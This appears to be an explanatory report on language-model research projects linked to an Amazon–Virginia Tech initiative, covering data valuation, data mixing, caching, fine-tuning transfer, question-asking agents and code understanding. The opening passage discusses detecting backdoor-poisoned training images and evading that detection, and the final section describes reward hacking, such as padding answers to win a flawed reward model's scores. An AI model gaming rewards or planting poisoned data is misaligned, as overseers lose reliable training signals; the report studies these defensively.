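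Just and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. When 2,500 of them contained a backdoor trigger, the lowest-valued fifth of the data included at least 80 percent of the poisoned images. When 12,500 images had strong visual noise, all of them were among the 15,000 lowest-valued images. The method had more trouble with irrelevant images that resembled the right ones. Among the first 500 images it flagged in each class, about 94 percent were irrelevant when deer were mixed in with trucks, but only about 46 percent were when cats were mixed in with dogs.

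LAVA needs a validation set, which a data buyer may not have. The main tests used 10,000 validation images, though LAVA still outperformed the other methods when each had only 500. An attacker might also evade detection with poisoned images designed to resemble clean ones.

LAVA, a related paper, appeared before the 2023-24 award. Its acknowledgments list Cisco, the National Science Foundation and Virginia Tech's engineering college. The only Amazon funding the paper mentions is a student fellowship held by one author, Yi Zeng.

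Jia's group later applied optimal transport to buying data. In *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (2023), the group considered sellers who reveal only a sample before a sale. In one test, a buyer could see 10,000 images from each source and had to choose 50,000 for training. The mix chosen by the group's method produced a more accurate model than those chosen by competing methods. The paper acknowledges only the National Science Foundation.

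LAVA had left language data for future work. In *Get more for less*, Kang, Just and colleagues (2024) from the same group chose text for an extra round of training before the main fine-tuning. They argued that this text should supply what the model lacks for the task rather than resemble the task. Suppose a model has learned from 99 percent cat examples and 1 percent dog examples, and its task is half cats and half dogs. Data that matches the task would be half cats, which the model already knows well, so their method would choose only dogs.

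Training on 10,000 chosen samples reduced the toxicity of GPT-2, an early language model, by 30 percent. Training on 150,000 samples improved average performance across eight specialised tasks by only 1.13 percent. One co-author, Anit Kumar Sahu, worked at Amazon, but that does not show that the faculty award paid for the research, so this also counts as a related paper.

The clearest output is *AutoScale* (2024), which acknowledges the initiative by name. It covers how much text to take from each source when training a language model, which fits the 2023-24 project. However, Jia held three awards as PI, and the acknowledgement does not specify which one.

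The group first trained a small model on equal amounts of data from every source. It then retrained the model twice for each source, once with triple the amount from that source and once with a third. With seven sources, that makes 15 training runs. The results show how quickly each source stops helping, and an optimisation program uses them to find the best mix.

The best mix of training data for a small run is usually wrong for a large one. *AutoScale* therefore finds the best mix at two smaller sizes and projects the trend to larger ones. In an invented example, the best small mix is 10 units of web text and 10 of Wikipedia, and the best medium mix is 30 and 20. Web text has tripled and Wikipedia has doubled, so the next step would be 90 and 40. Wikipedia's share falls from 50 to 40 to 31 percent. In the group's experiments, tidy sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers likewise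 helped most in small runs, while varied web text kept helping in larger ones.

The main test trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 3 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The score was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *AutoScale*'s mix reached an average of 21.1, compared with 21.7 for the best competing method, and matched the competing methods' final scores with 25 to 37 percent fewer training steps. It did worse on computer code, with a perplexity of 7.5 against 5.8 for an equal mix trained on 30 percent more text, so the mix as it stands is a poor choice for a coding model. For BERT, an older kind of language model, the saving in training was 10 percent in the longest run.

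These models are far smaller than the 180-billion-parameter models in Xiong's project description. The group warned that a projected mix is not guaranteed to be the best at its target size.

### Training without waiting for the slowest machine

Developers train large models by dividing the data among many machines, or workers. At each step, every worker calculates a gradient, a list of parameter changes based on its share of the data. A central server adds up the gradients and updates the model. One slow or broken worker can hold up all the others.

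Xiong, Gretchen Matthews and Pedro Soto proposed to solve this with erasure coding, which adds enough redundancy to a set of messages that the receiver can do without some of them. A textbook illustration, which does not come from their project, uses three workers and three parts of the data with gradients *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃. Each worker processes two parts and sends one combined message:

- Worker A sends *g*₁/2 + *g*₂.
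- Worker B sends *g*₂ − *g*₃.
- Worker C sends *g*₁/2 + *g*₃.

The server needs *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃, which it can calculate from any two messages as 2A − B, A + C, or B + 2C. If the gradients are 4, 1 and 3, the messages are 3, −2 and 5, and all three calculations give 8.

With the code, each worker does twice the work. If one part takes 10 seconds, a coded step takes 20 seconds, even when one worker fails. An uncoded step has to wait for the slowest worker, so the code saves time only if that worker needs more than 20 seconds.

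This simple code doesn't shorten the messages either. Each is as long as a full gradient, or 360 gigabytes for 180 billion parameters at two bytes each. According to Virginia Tech's 2024 description, the team therefore also planned to compress the messages while limiting the work of encoding and decoding, and it intended to release open-source software. Neither the announcement nor the initiative's website names a paper or gives test results, so they don't show how much time the team's codes save.

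### Answering repeated questions from a cache

A cache is a store of earlier answers. Conventional caches match questions by their wording, so they miss rephrased questions. For a 2024-25 project, Gulzar planned a cache that would match questions by meaning and answer them on the user's device, without running the language model again.

Gill, Ahmed, Gulzar and colleagues (2024) had already built such a system in *MeanCache*. They asked 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students, to run a script on their question histories. Of about 27,000 questions, 31 percent closely resembled an earlier question from the same person. This share may differ for other groups of users.

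MeanCache uses a small model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the new embedding, *E*₁, with each stored one, *E*₂, using cosine similarity:

similarity = (*E*₁ · *E*₂) ÷ (‖*E*₁‖ × ‖*E*₂‖).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the lengths of the two arrows that the lists represent. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same with two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (5, 0), it is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60. With the better of two embedding models, the best threshold was 0.83, so the first pair would count as a match and the second would not.

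The right answer to some requests depends on the earlier conversation. "Change the color to red" needs a different answer if the user first asked for a circle than if they asked for a line. MeanCache therefore also compares the earlier conversation before it returns a stored answer.

Gill and colleagues compared MeanCache with GPTCache, a widely used open-source system. The main test had 1,000 questions, of which 300 were repeats. A smaller test included follow-up questions, which GPT-4 helped create.

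| Result | MeanCache | GPTCache |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats recognised, out of 300 | about 234 | about 255 |
| New questions wrongly matched, out of 700 | 89 | 233 |
| Share of cached answers that were wrong | 28% | 48% |
| Wrong matches in the follow-up test, out of 100 | 3 | 54 |

MeanCache recognised 78 percent of repeated questions and wrongly matched 13 percent of new ones. That is much better than GPTCache, but more than a quarter of the answers it returned from the cache still belonged to a different question. Users have to ask again when this happens, or are left with the wrong answer if they don't notice. A higher threshold for matching questions would reduce these errors but miss more repeats.

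The system learns its threshold partly from users, counting a cached answer as a mistake when a user rejects it. It also improves its embedding model through federated learning, which raised the precision of its matches from 74 to 85 percent in a simulation with 20 devices.

The paper dates from March 2024, before the 2024-25 awards, and does not acknowledge the initiative, so it is a related paper rather than a product of the award. It was probably the basis for the proposal, since the award's stated goal is almost the same. The funded plan added several levels of cache for different kinds of repetition and a study of what users want when they repeat a question. Gulzar's 2025-26 award is for research on how well language models understand code.

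### Reusing fine-tuning on a new model

When a developer releases a new base model, everyone who fine-tuned the old one has to choose between staying with it and paying to fine-tune again. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested a cheaper option. They subtracted the old base model from its fine-tuned version, parameter by parameter, and added the difference to the new base:

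new tuned model ≈ new base + (old tuned model − old base).

If fine-tuning raised one parameter from 0.50 to 0.53, and the new base has 0.48 in the same place, adding the 0.03 increase gives 0.51. The calculation requires no training, but the two models must have their parameters arranged the same way.

The table shows the results of adding the difference from Llama 3.0, an open model with eight billion parameters, to the Llama 3.1 base. The last column gives the results for Llama 3.1 Instruct, the developer's own fine-tuned version. All figures are percentages.

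| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Base plus old difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| Reasoning (ARC) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

The transferred difference made the base model follow instructions, but general knowledge got slightly worse. It recovered only about a third of the improvement in competition mathematics, because it came from an older fine-tuning and lacked the skills that only the newer one taught.

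The method may be most useful for languages with little training data. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on three languages and applied the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Scores on a knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2 percent in Turkish and from 27.6 to 32.3 percent in Malagasy. In Sinhala the score fell slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3 percent, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct.

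To find out when transfer fails, the researchers took five snapshots from the original training of another open model, OLMo 2. They fine-tuned each one on the same mathematics problems and added the resulting difference in weights to the other snapshots. The final snapshot scored 65.5 percent on school mathematics before any fine-tuning, and 75.5 percent when fine-tuned directly. Adding the previous snapshot's difference instead raised its score to 77.1 percent, but adding the earliest snapshot's difference lowered it to 19.6 percent.

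Transfer worked best when the two models' parameters were close enough that performance should hold up along a straight line between them. The receiving model also had to be good to begin with. The earliest snapshot reached 19.0 percent with the best borrowed difference, compared with 45.1 percent after its own fine-tuning.

A poor match does little harm if the developer can train the model further. After more fine-tuning, the score of the final snapshot with the earliest difference rose from 19.6 to 78.6 percent, again better than direct fine-tuning. The saving here comes from needing fewer training steps.

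Lin and colleagues posted the paper in March 2025. Virginia Tech announced Vu's 2025-26 award under the same title that autumn, so the award cannot have paid for the results in the first version. In the acknowledgements, Lin and colleagues thank Naren Ramakrishnan, the initiative's director, for discussions but name no funder. The committee evidently backed an idea that had already worked, which lowered its risk, and the money probably supports further research. An obvious next step would be to test much larger models, since the main experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters.

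## Projects on conversation, reasoning and agents

The remaining eight of the first 18 projects concern using models for tasks such as answering questions from documents, finding faults in programs or doing household chores. Only Ismini Lourentzou's first project has reported outputs. Lifu Huang, Xuan Wang and Muhammad Ali Gulzar each have a paper closely related to an award. For the other four projects, Virginia Tech describes the plans but not the results.

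### An agent that asks questions

An embodied agent is a program that acts through a robot or a simulated body. Most such agents follow instructions without asking for help, even when the instructions are unclear. In the 2022-23 project, Lourentzou wanted an agent that would ask. In *ELBA*, Shen, Bis and colleagues (2023) built one for simulated homes, where its tasks include making coffee and putting all the salt shakers in one cabinet.

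At each step, a network reads the dialogue so far, the agent's camera views and its past actions. It then gives a probability to every possible next action. If the probabilities are spread out, the agent is unsure. One version of ELBA measures the spread as entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ × log *p*₁ + *p*₂ × log *p*₂ + …).

Suppose there are three possible actions. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39 (using natural logarithms). With 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 1.09. The threshold is 0.9, so the agent would consider a question only in the second case. It then works as follows:

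1. A planner, which is a small language model, predicts the remaining sub-goals, such as "find mug" and "pick up mug".
2. The sub-goals and the nouns in them become candidate answers, and a second language model writes a question to fit each one. ELBA also fills in templates such as "Where is [object]?", partly with facts from the simulator.
3. Another network scores how well each question and answer fit the situation, and the agent picks a pair from the top few.
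4. The agent recalculates its probabilities with the pair added to the dialogue. If the entropy falls, it "asks" the question and acts on the new probabilities. Otherwise it goes ahead without asking.

ELBA therefore has each answer before it produces the question, and no person replies. For the free-form questions, the answer is the planner's prediction of the next step. Some template answers contain real information that a person in the room could supply, such as an object's location. The tests measure whether this extra text improves the agent's choices, but not how well the agent would use a person's answers.

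Shen and colleagues tested ELBA on TEACh, a collection of more than 3,000 dialogues in which pairs of people complete household tasks in a simulator. The table compares ELBA with the same action network when it asks no questions. A task can have several goal conditions, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. The weighted score gives less credit to an agent that takes more steps than the reference solution. All figures are percentages.

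| Measure | Familiar rooms, no questions | Familiar rooms, ELBA | New rooms, no questions | New rooms, ELBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conditions met | 15.7 | 19.2 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Tasks completed | 15.1 | 15.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Tasks completed, weighted for length | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

ELBA improved most clearly on goal conditions in familiar rooms, but it still failed 84 percent of tasks there and 94 percent in new rooms. Its weighted score in familiar rooms fell, which suggests that it took longer routes when it succeeded.

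With template questions, ELBA asked an average of 44 questions per task. A version that asked every three steps performed better but needed 102. Few people would be willing to answer that many questions in either case. *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, 2025) also uses an agent's uncertainty to keep its dialogue with a person short.

The questions themselves helped the agent. When Shen and colleagues replaced each template question with an empty string but kept the answer, task completion in familiar rooms fell from 16.0 to 14.4 percent, below that of the agent that never asks. But the questions were often badly timed. In a small user study of six examples, participants judged 81 percent of the questions relevant to the task and 61 percent relevant to the step at hand. One agent asked about the colour of a cabinet before it had picked up the salt shaker. Shen and colleagues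 attribute such errors to the planner, which offers every future sub-goal as a candidate answer instead of only the next one.

Shen and colleagues first posted the paper, a reported output, in February 2023 and published it in 2025 at WACV, a computer-vision conference. It acknowledges the Amazon–Virginia Tech initiative and DARPA, a US defence research agency, and two of its four authors worked at Amazon.

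### Training on an invented language

The same project explored whether a language that programs invent could help train models that handle both images and text. Ogunleye, Vickery and Lourentzou (2025), in *Emergent Corpus Pre-Training Benefits Vision Language Models*, used a guessing game in which a "speaker" program receives a picture and sends a string of numbers, and a "listener" program has to pick that picture out of a group. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, but patterns emerge. In the paper's examples, 2430 goes with broccoli, 222 with food in general and 309 with vehicles. The position of 309 in the string seems to separate motorbikes from trucks.

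The researchers trained a model on pictures paired with these strings, then fine-tuned it on ordinary English. A poster by Ogunleye and colleagues compares this with no earlier training and with earlier training on human language.

| Task | No earlier training | Invented language | Human language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding what a phrase describes, such as "woman with red jacket" | 10.0% | 23.8% | 40.2% |
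| Answering questions about pictures | 40.8% | 45.5% | 51.3% |

The paper's headline improvement of 108.6 percent on the first task is relative to a model with no earlier training. Human language works much better when it is available, so the invented language is most useful when captions are scarce.

The 2025 paper adds a larger model, LLaVA-1.5-EC, which used 558,000 images and no human-written captions. It scored 40.0 on VizWiz, a test of questions about photographs, compared with 35.2 for Qwen-VL, which was trained on over a billion captioned images. However, standard LLaVA models start from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, so the invented strings probably replaced the captions but not all human language.

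Virginia Tech's project report describes the earlier result and names Makanjuola Ogunleye as the paper's first author, but omits the title. A third part of the project concerned social norms and physiological influences when people and agents work together, but the report gives only its aims. Amazon also chose Lourentzou's team as one of ten for its TaskBot Challenge, a contest for conversational assistants.

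Lourentzou's 2023-24 project was about agents that keep track of changes in a home. Its title refers to scene graphs, which record objects and the relations between them, such as "mug on table". After an agent slices a tomato, for example, its graph should show slices. Virginia Tech also listed adapting to people's preferences as an aim. The university's descriptions of the project don't mention a paper.

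### From a question to a supported answer

Wang's 2024-25 project addresses reasoning over long documents, including multi-hop questions, where one answer depends on another. *STOC-TOT* (Bi, Hajialigol and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which film Chris Tucker made with the actor who received the 2016 Academy Honorary Award. A reader has to identify the actor, Jackie Chan, before looking for the film, *Rush Hour*.

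In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning in one line of steps and has no way to turn back after a mistake. Tree-of-thought prompting keeps several lines open. STOC-TOT adds a probability for each line and limits the words the model can use in its answers. With invented sub-questions and probabilities, the example would run like this:

1. The model receives the question and a pool of passages, some of them irrelevant. It proposes two sub-questions, "Which actor received the 2016 award?" and "Who has co-starred with Chris Tucker?", and each starts a branch.
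2. The model checks whether a sub-question only rewords the one before it. If so, that branch stops.
3. The model answers each sub-question using only words from the original question and the passages.
4. It then rates each branch, considering whether the sub-question is clear, whether it follows from earlier steps and whether the evidence fully supports the answer. "Jackie Chan" gets 0.9. The other branch gets 0.5, because Tucker has worked with many actors.
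5. On the first branch, the model now asks which film Chan made with Tucker, answers "Rush Hour" and rates this step 0.8. The branch's total is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the other branch ends at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, "Rush Hour" is the final answer.

With open models, the program can block every word outside the permitted list. OpenAI's models do not allow this, so the program can only state the limit in the prompt. Even a strict limit blocks only words that are absent from the evidence, so a wrong name that appears in the passages can still get through. The same model also writes and checks the answer.

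Bi and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and the harder MuSiQue. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Method | GPT-4, HotpotQA | GPT-4, MuSiQue | Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 51.0 | 31.5 | 27.5 | 12.0 |
| Chain of thought | 52.0 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 12.5 |
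| Tree of thought | 55.0 | 35.0 | 30.5 | 12.0 |
| STOC-TOT without the word limit | 59.5 | 38.5 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| STOC-TOT | 62.0 | 42.0 | 33.0 | 14.5 |

With GPT-4, the method answered 14 more questions correctly out of 200 than tree of thought on each dataset, a gain of seven points. With Llama 3 on HotpotQA, it answered only one more correctly than chain of thought. The method probably needs a model that is already good at evaluating its own steps.

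Two of the paper's five authors worked at Amazon's Alexa division, and Virginia Tech's description of the award shares phrases with the paper's abstract. But the paper came out in July 2024, before Virginia Tech announced the award, and a link is unconfirmed, so it counts as a related paper. The funded plan goes further than the paper and includes fine-tuning open models designed for long texts, such as Mamba, which keeps a compressed running record of the text it has processed. Virginia Tech's later summary also mentions prompts that adapt to the type of reasoning and a tool for mapping the meaning of sentences.

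### Checking and rating a chatbot's replies

Wang's 2023-24 project also had a model generate questions for itself, this time to check facts in conversation, a technique Virginia Tech called "self-talk". Before giving advice on health or money, for example, a chatbot would question its draft reply, look for mistakes and supply evidence. A model that has learned something false may confirm it when checking itself, so much depends on where the evidence comes from. The published description doesn't make that source clear and gives no test results.

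Huang's project from the same year had two parts. The first would add retrieval to a conversation model, so that it could look up facts in outside sources instead of relying only on its parameters. This should make the model easier to keep up to date, since changing a source takes much less work than retraining. Virginia Tech's descriptions include no results from this part.

The second part would simulate human ratings of a chatbot's replies, which was also the aim of *X-Eval* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Asking people to rate replies is slow, and using a large commercial model costs money and raises privacy concerns. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned an open model with 780 million parameters on ten existing sets of human ratings of conversations, summaries and sentences generated from data.

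They turned the ratings into four kinds of exercise: giving a score, choosing the better of two texts, ranking three, and answering a yes-or-no question. A second round of training added ratings of other qualities as clues. A reply that sounds unnatural, for instance, is unlikely to be engaging. To rate a new reply, the model answers a question such as "Is this response fluent?", and its probabilities for the two possible answers give the score:

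score = *P*(Yes) ÷ (*P*(Yes) + *P*(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Liu and colleagues then compared how X-Eval and people ranked the same texts, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On the Topical-Chat dataset, X-Eval averaged 0.605, and a rating method based on GPT-4, a much larger and more expensive model, averaged 0.588. On a second measure of agreement, GPT-4 was ahead, 0.575 to 0.540. X-Eval did less well with qualities that were not in its training, such as depth and likeability. It scored 0.485 against GPT-4's 0.573 for whole conversations, and 0.398 against 0.455 for single replies.

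X-Eval appeared in November 2023, during the award year. One author, Reza Ghanadan, led the initiative for Amazon, and another, Ying Shen, held one of that year's student fellowships. The paper fits the faculty award closely, but a link between them is unconfirmed, so it also counts only as a related paper.

### Finding the same fault twice

Gulzar's earlier award was for a cache of chatbot answers. The 2025-26 project studies how well language models understand code, rather than how well they write it. A programmer who understands a program can ignore a misleading comment, because comments don't affect what the program does.

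Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, turned this idea into an automatic test. They took 637 Python and 670 Java programs, each with a description of its purpose, and made copies that each contained a one-line fault, such as a loop that ended one step early or a plus swapped for a minus. They gave a model the description and the faulty program and asked for the number of the faulty line. When the model got it right, they altered the program without changing its behaviour and asked again, without reminding the model of its first answer.

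In one example, the program places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another, but a fault makes a loop skip the last row. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the fault. The researchers then renamed the main function from `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and the variable `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment that the function counts queens. After these changes, the model identified a different line as the fault, the one that saves finished solutions.

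Across 750,013 tasks, models failed to find a fault they had found before in 78 percent of cases. The ten models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, and the open models Llama 3.1, Phi-4, Qwen2.5-Coder and QwQ. Some changes did more damage than others:

| Change | Faults found again |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 29.0% |
| Misleading comments | 25.6% |
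| Code that never runs or has no use | 20.4% |

The researchers changed the order of functions only in Java, where doing so reduced accuracy by 83 percent. The position of the fault also mattered, as 56 percent of the faults that models found were in the first quarter of a program and 6 percent were in the last.

Some of the 78 percent may be due to chance. The test includes only faults that a model found on its first try, and a model that guessed correctly once may miss the same fault on a second try, even if the program is unchanged. Haroon and colleagues do not describe a repeat run on unaltered programs, which would show how often this happens. Chance cannot explain everything, though, because accuracy fell as the number of alterations rose. Between one alteration and eight, it dropped from 42.9 to 29.3 percent in Python and from 15.8 to 8.6 percent in Java.

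The models also worked from a single prompt and could not run the programs. Traditional fault-finding tools run tests, so comments and names do not affect them. A coding agent that runs tests could gain some of the same protection. Haroon and colleagues found improvements of only 1 to 2 percent between versions of Claude and Gemini, but the newest model they tested dates from 2025, so the failure rate may not hold for newer models.

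Haroon and colleagues first posted this related paper in April 2025, before the award, and it has no acknowledgements. It appears to be a retitled version of *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, and the figures here come from the March 2026 revision. The award extends the work to how a model's poor understanding of code affects the tasks that come after the code is written. Virginia Tech says the results could eventually help developers decide which training data to use first in fine-tuning.

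### Richer rewards and better rankings

Ming Jin, whose earlier award concerned the competing interests of chatbot users and providers, received the 2025-26 award for a project on new reward signals in reinforcement learning. A typical reward is one number. If a model makes a mistake in the fourth line of a ten-line proof, a score of zero shows that something is wrong but not where. A critique could point to the fourth line, and a hint could suggest checking the sign of a term. Virginia Tech says earlier research has found combining these signals promising for making training more efficient.

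The project also addresses reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. Developers often train a second model to give the rewards, and that model can be flawed. If it gives long answers higher scores, for example, the first model may learn to pad. A critique that has to identify a particular error is less likely to reward padding, but a model that writes critiques can make mistakes too. Detailed feedback also takes more computing than a single number, although the project is meant to reduce the amount of computing needed. The announcement reports no experiments, so it is too early to tell whether the approach reduces reward hacking.

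Dawei Zhou and Bo Ji's 2024-25 project applied language models to recommendations. A shop with millions of products cannot have a language model read about all of them for every customer, but a system that needs less computation can first pick a short list for the language model to put in order. This second step, called re-ranking, also limits the model's choices to products in the catalogue.

Virginia Tech's description mentions "re-rank aggregation" for this final stage, which suggests combining several rankings into one. With three products, a simple textbook method gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. If a model ranks them A, B, C on one run, B, A, C on another and B, C, A on a third, A gets three points, B five and C one, so B goes first. Combining rankings makes the result depend less on any single run, but each extra run requires more computation.

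The project's title also includes "black-box prompt optimization", which means improving the instructions to a model by trying different wordings and comparing the results. This would let a company tune a recommender that runs on another company's model. The researchers also wanted the system to give customers transparent and reliable responses. In its descriptions of the project, Virginia Tech does not explain how the researchers would measure either quality, and it names no papers from the project.
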